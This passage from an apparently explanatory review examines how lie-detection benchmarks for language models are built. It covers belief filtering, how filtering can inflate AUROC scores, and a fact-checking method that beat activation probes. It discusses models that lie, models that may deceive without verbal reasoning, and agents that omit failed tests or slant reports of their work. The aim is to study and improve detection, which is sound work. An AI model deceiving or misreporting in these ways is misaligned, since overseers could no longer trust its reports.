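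Checking the written reasoning is a better reply, because the belief and the false statement appear in the same response. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models, but worry that it finds only lies that the model thinks through in words, and that future models may deceive without doing so. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They also concede that some of their roleplaying prompts may change the model's belief, and recommend Varied Deception mainly for comparing detectors.

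### Whether filtering makes the test too easy

Belief checks remove wrong labels, but they can also remove the examples that would be hardest for a detector to classify in practice, such as honest mistakes. If a test contains only questions that the model can answer correctly, nearly every false statement in it is a lie, so a detector of factual errors will look like a detector of lies.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements in ordinary use: 700 true ones, 200 honest mistakes and 100 lies. A perfect detector of false statements would flag the mistakes as well as the lies, so only a third of the 300 statements it flagged would be lies. Its AUROC for lies would be 0.89. If a filter removed the honest mistakes from the dataset, the AUROC would rise to 1, although the detector hadn't changed.

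In the contest that EleutherAI entered, its fact-checking method outperformed the three activation probes that the organisers provided as baselines. The method, which had no access to activations, used a small language model to answer the question from its own knowledge, list the claims in the suspect's reply and judge whether any were false or misleading. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.57–0.64 for the probes. EleutherAI questions whether this is truly lie detection, since the suspect could have a hidden belief that the method never examines. It also notes that current benchmarks suit concrete claims that researchers can check against an established belief. An agent that leaves out a failed test or gives a slanted report of its work may deceive people without making any such claim.

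Cooney and colleagues point out that demonstrating a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so requiring proof of belief also limits a dataset to lies that some method can already detect. If detection methods tend to succeed on the same lies, a new detector will score higher on such a dataset than on lies that leave less evidence.

Filtering also raises scores by making the labels cleaner, so a higher score doesn't prove that the test became too easy. In the earlier example, where 17% of apparent lies were guesses, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on clean labels would score about 0.83 if the model's activations for the guesses looked like its activations for honest statements. Removing the guesses would restore the score to 0.90. A much larger increase would suggest that the filter had also removed difficult examples.

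None of these projects reports a probe's score before and after belief filtering, so the size of either effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by scoring the same probe on all the statements, then separately on those that pass the check and those that fail. They should also train a second probe on the filtered data and compare the two on statements with carefully checked labels. MASK records when a model has no consistent belief, and running a lie detector on those examples would show how often it labels uncertainty as lying.
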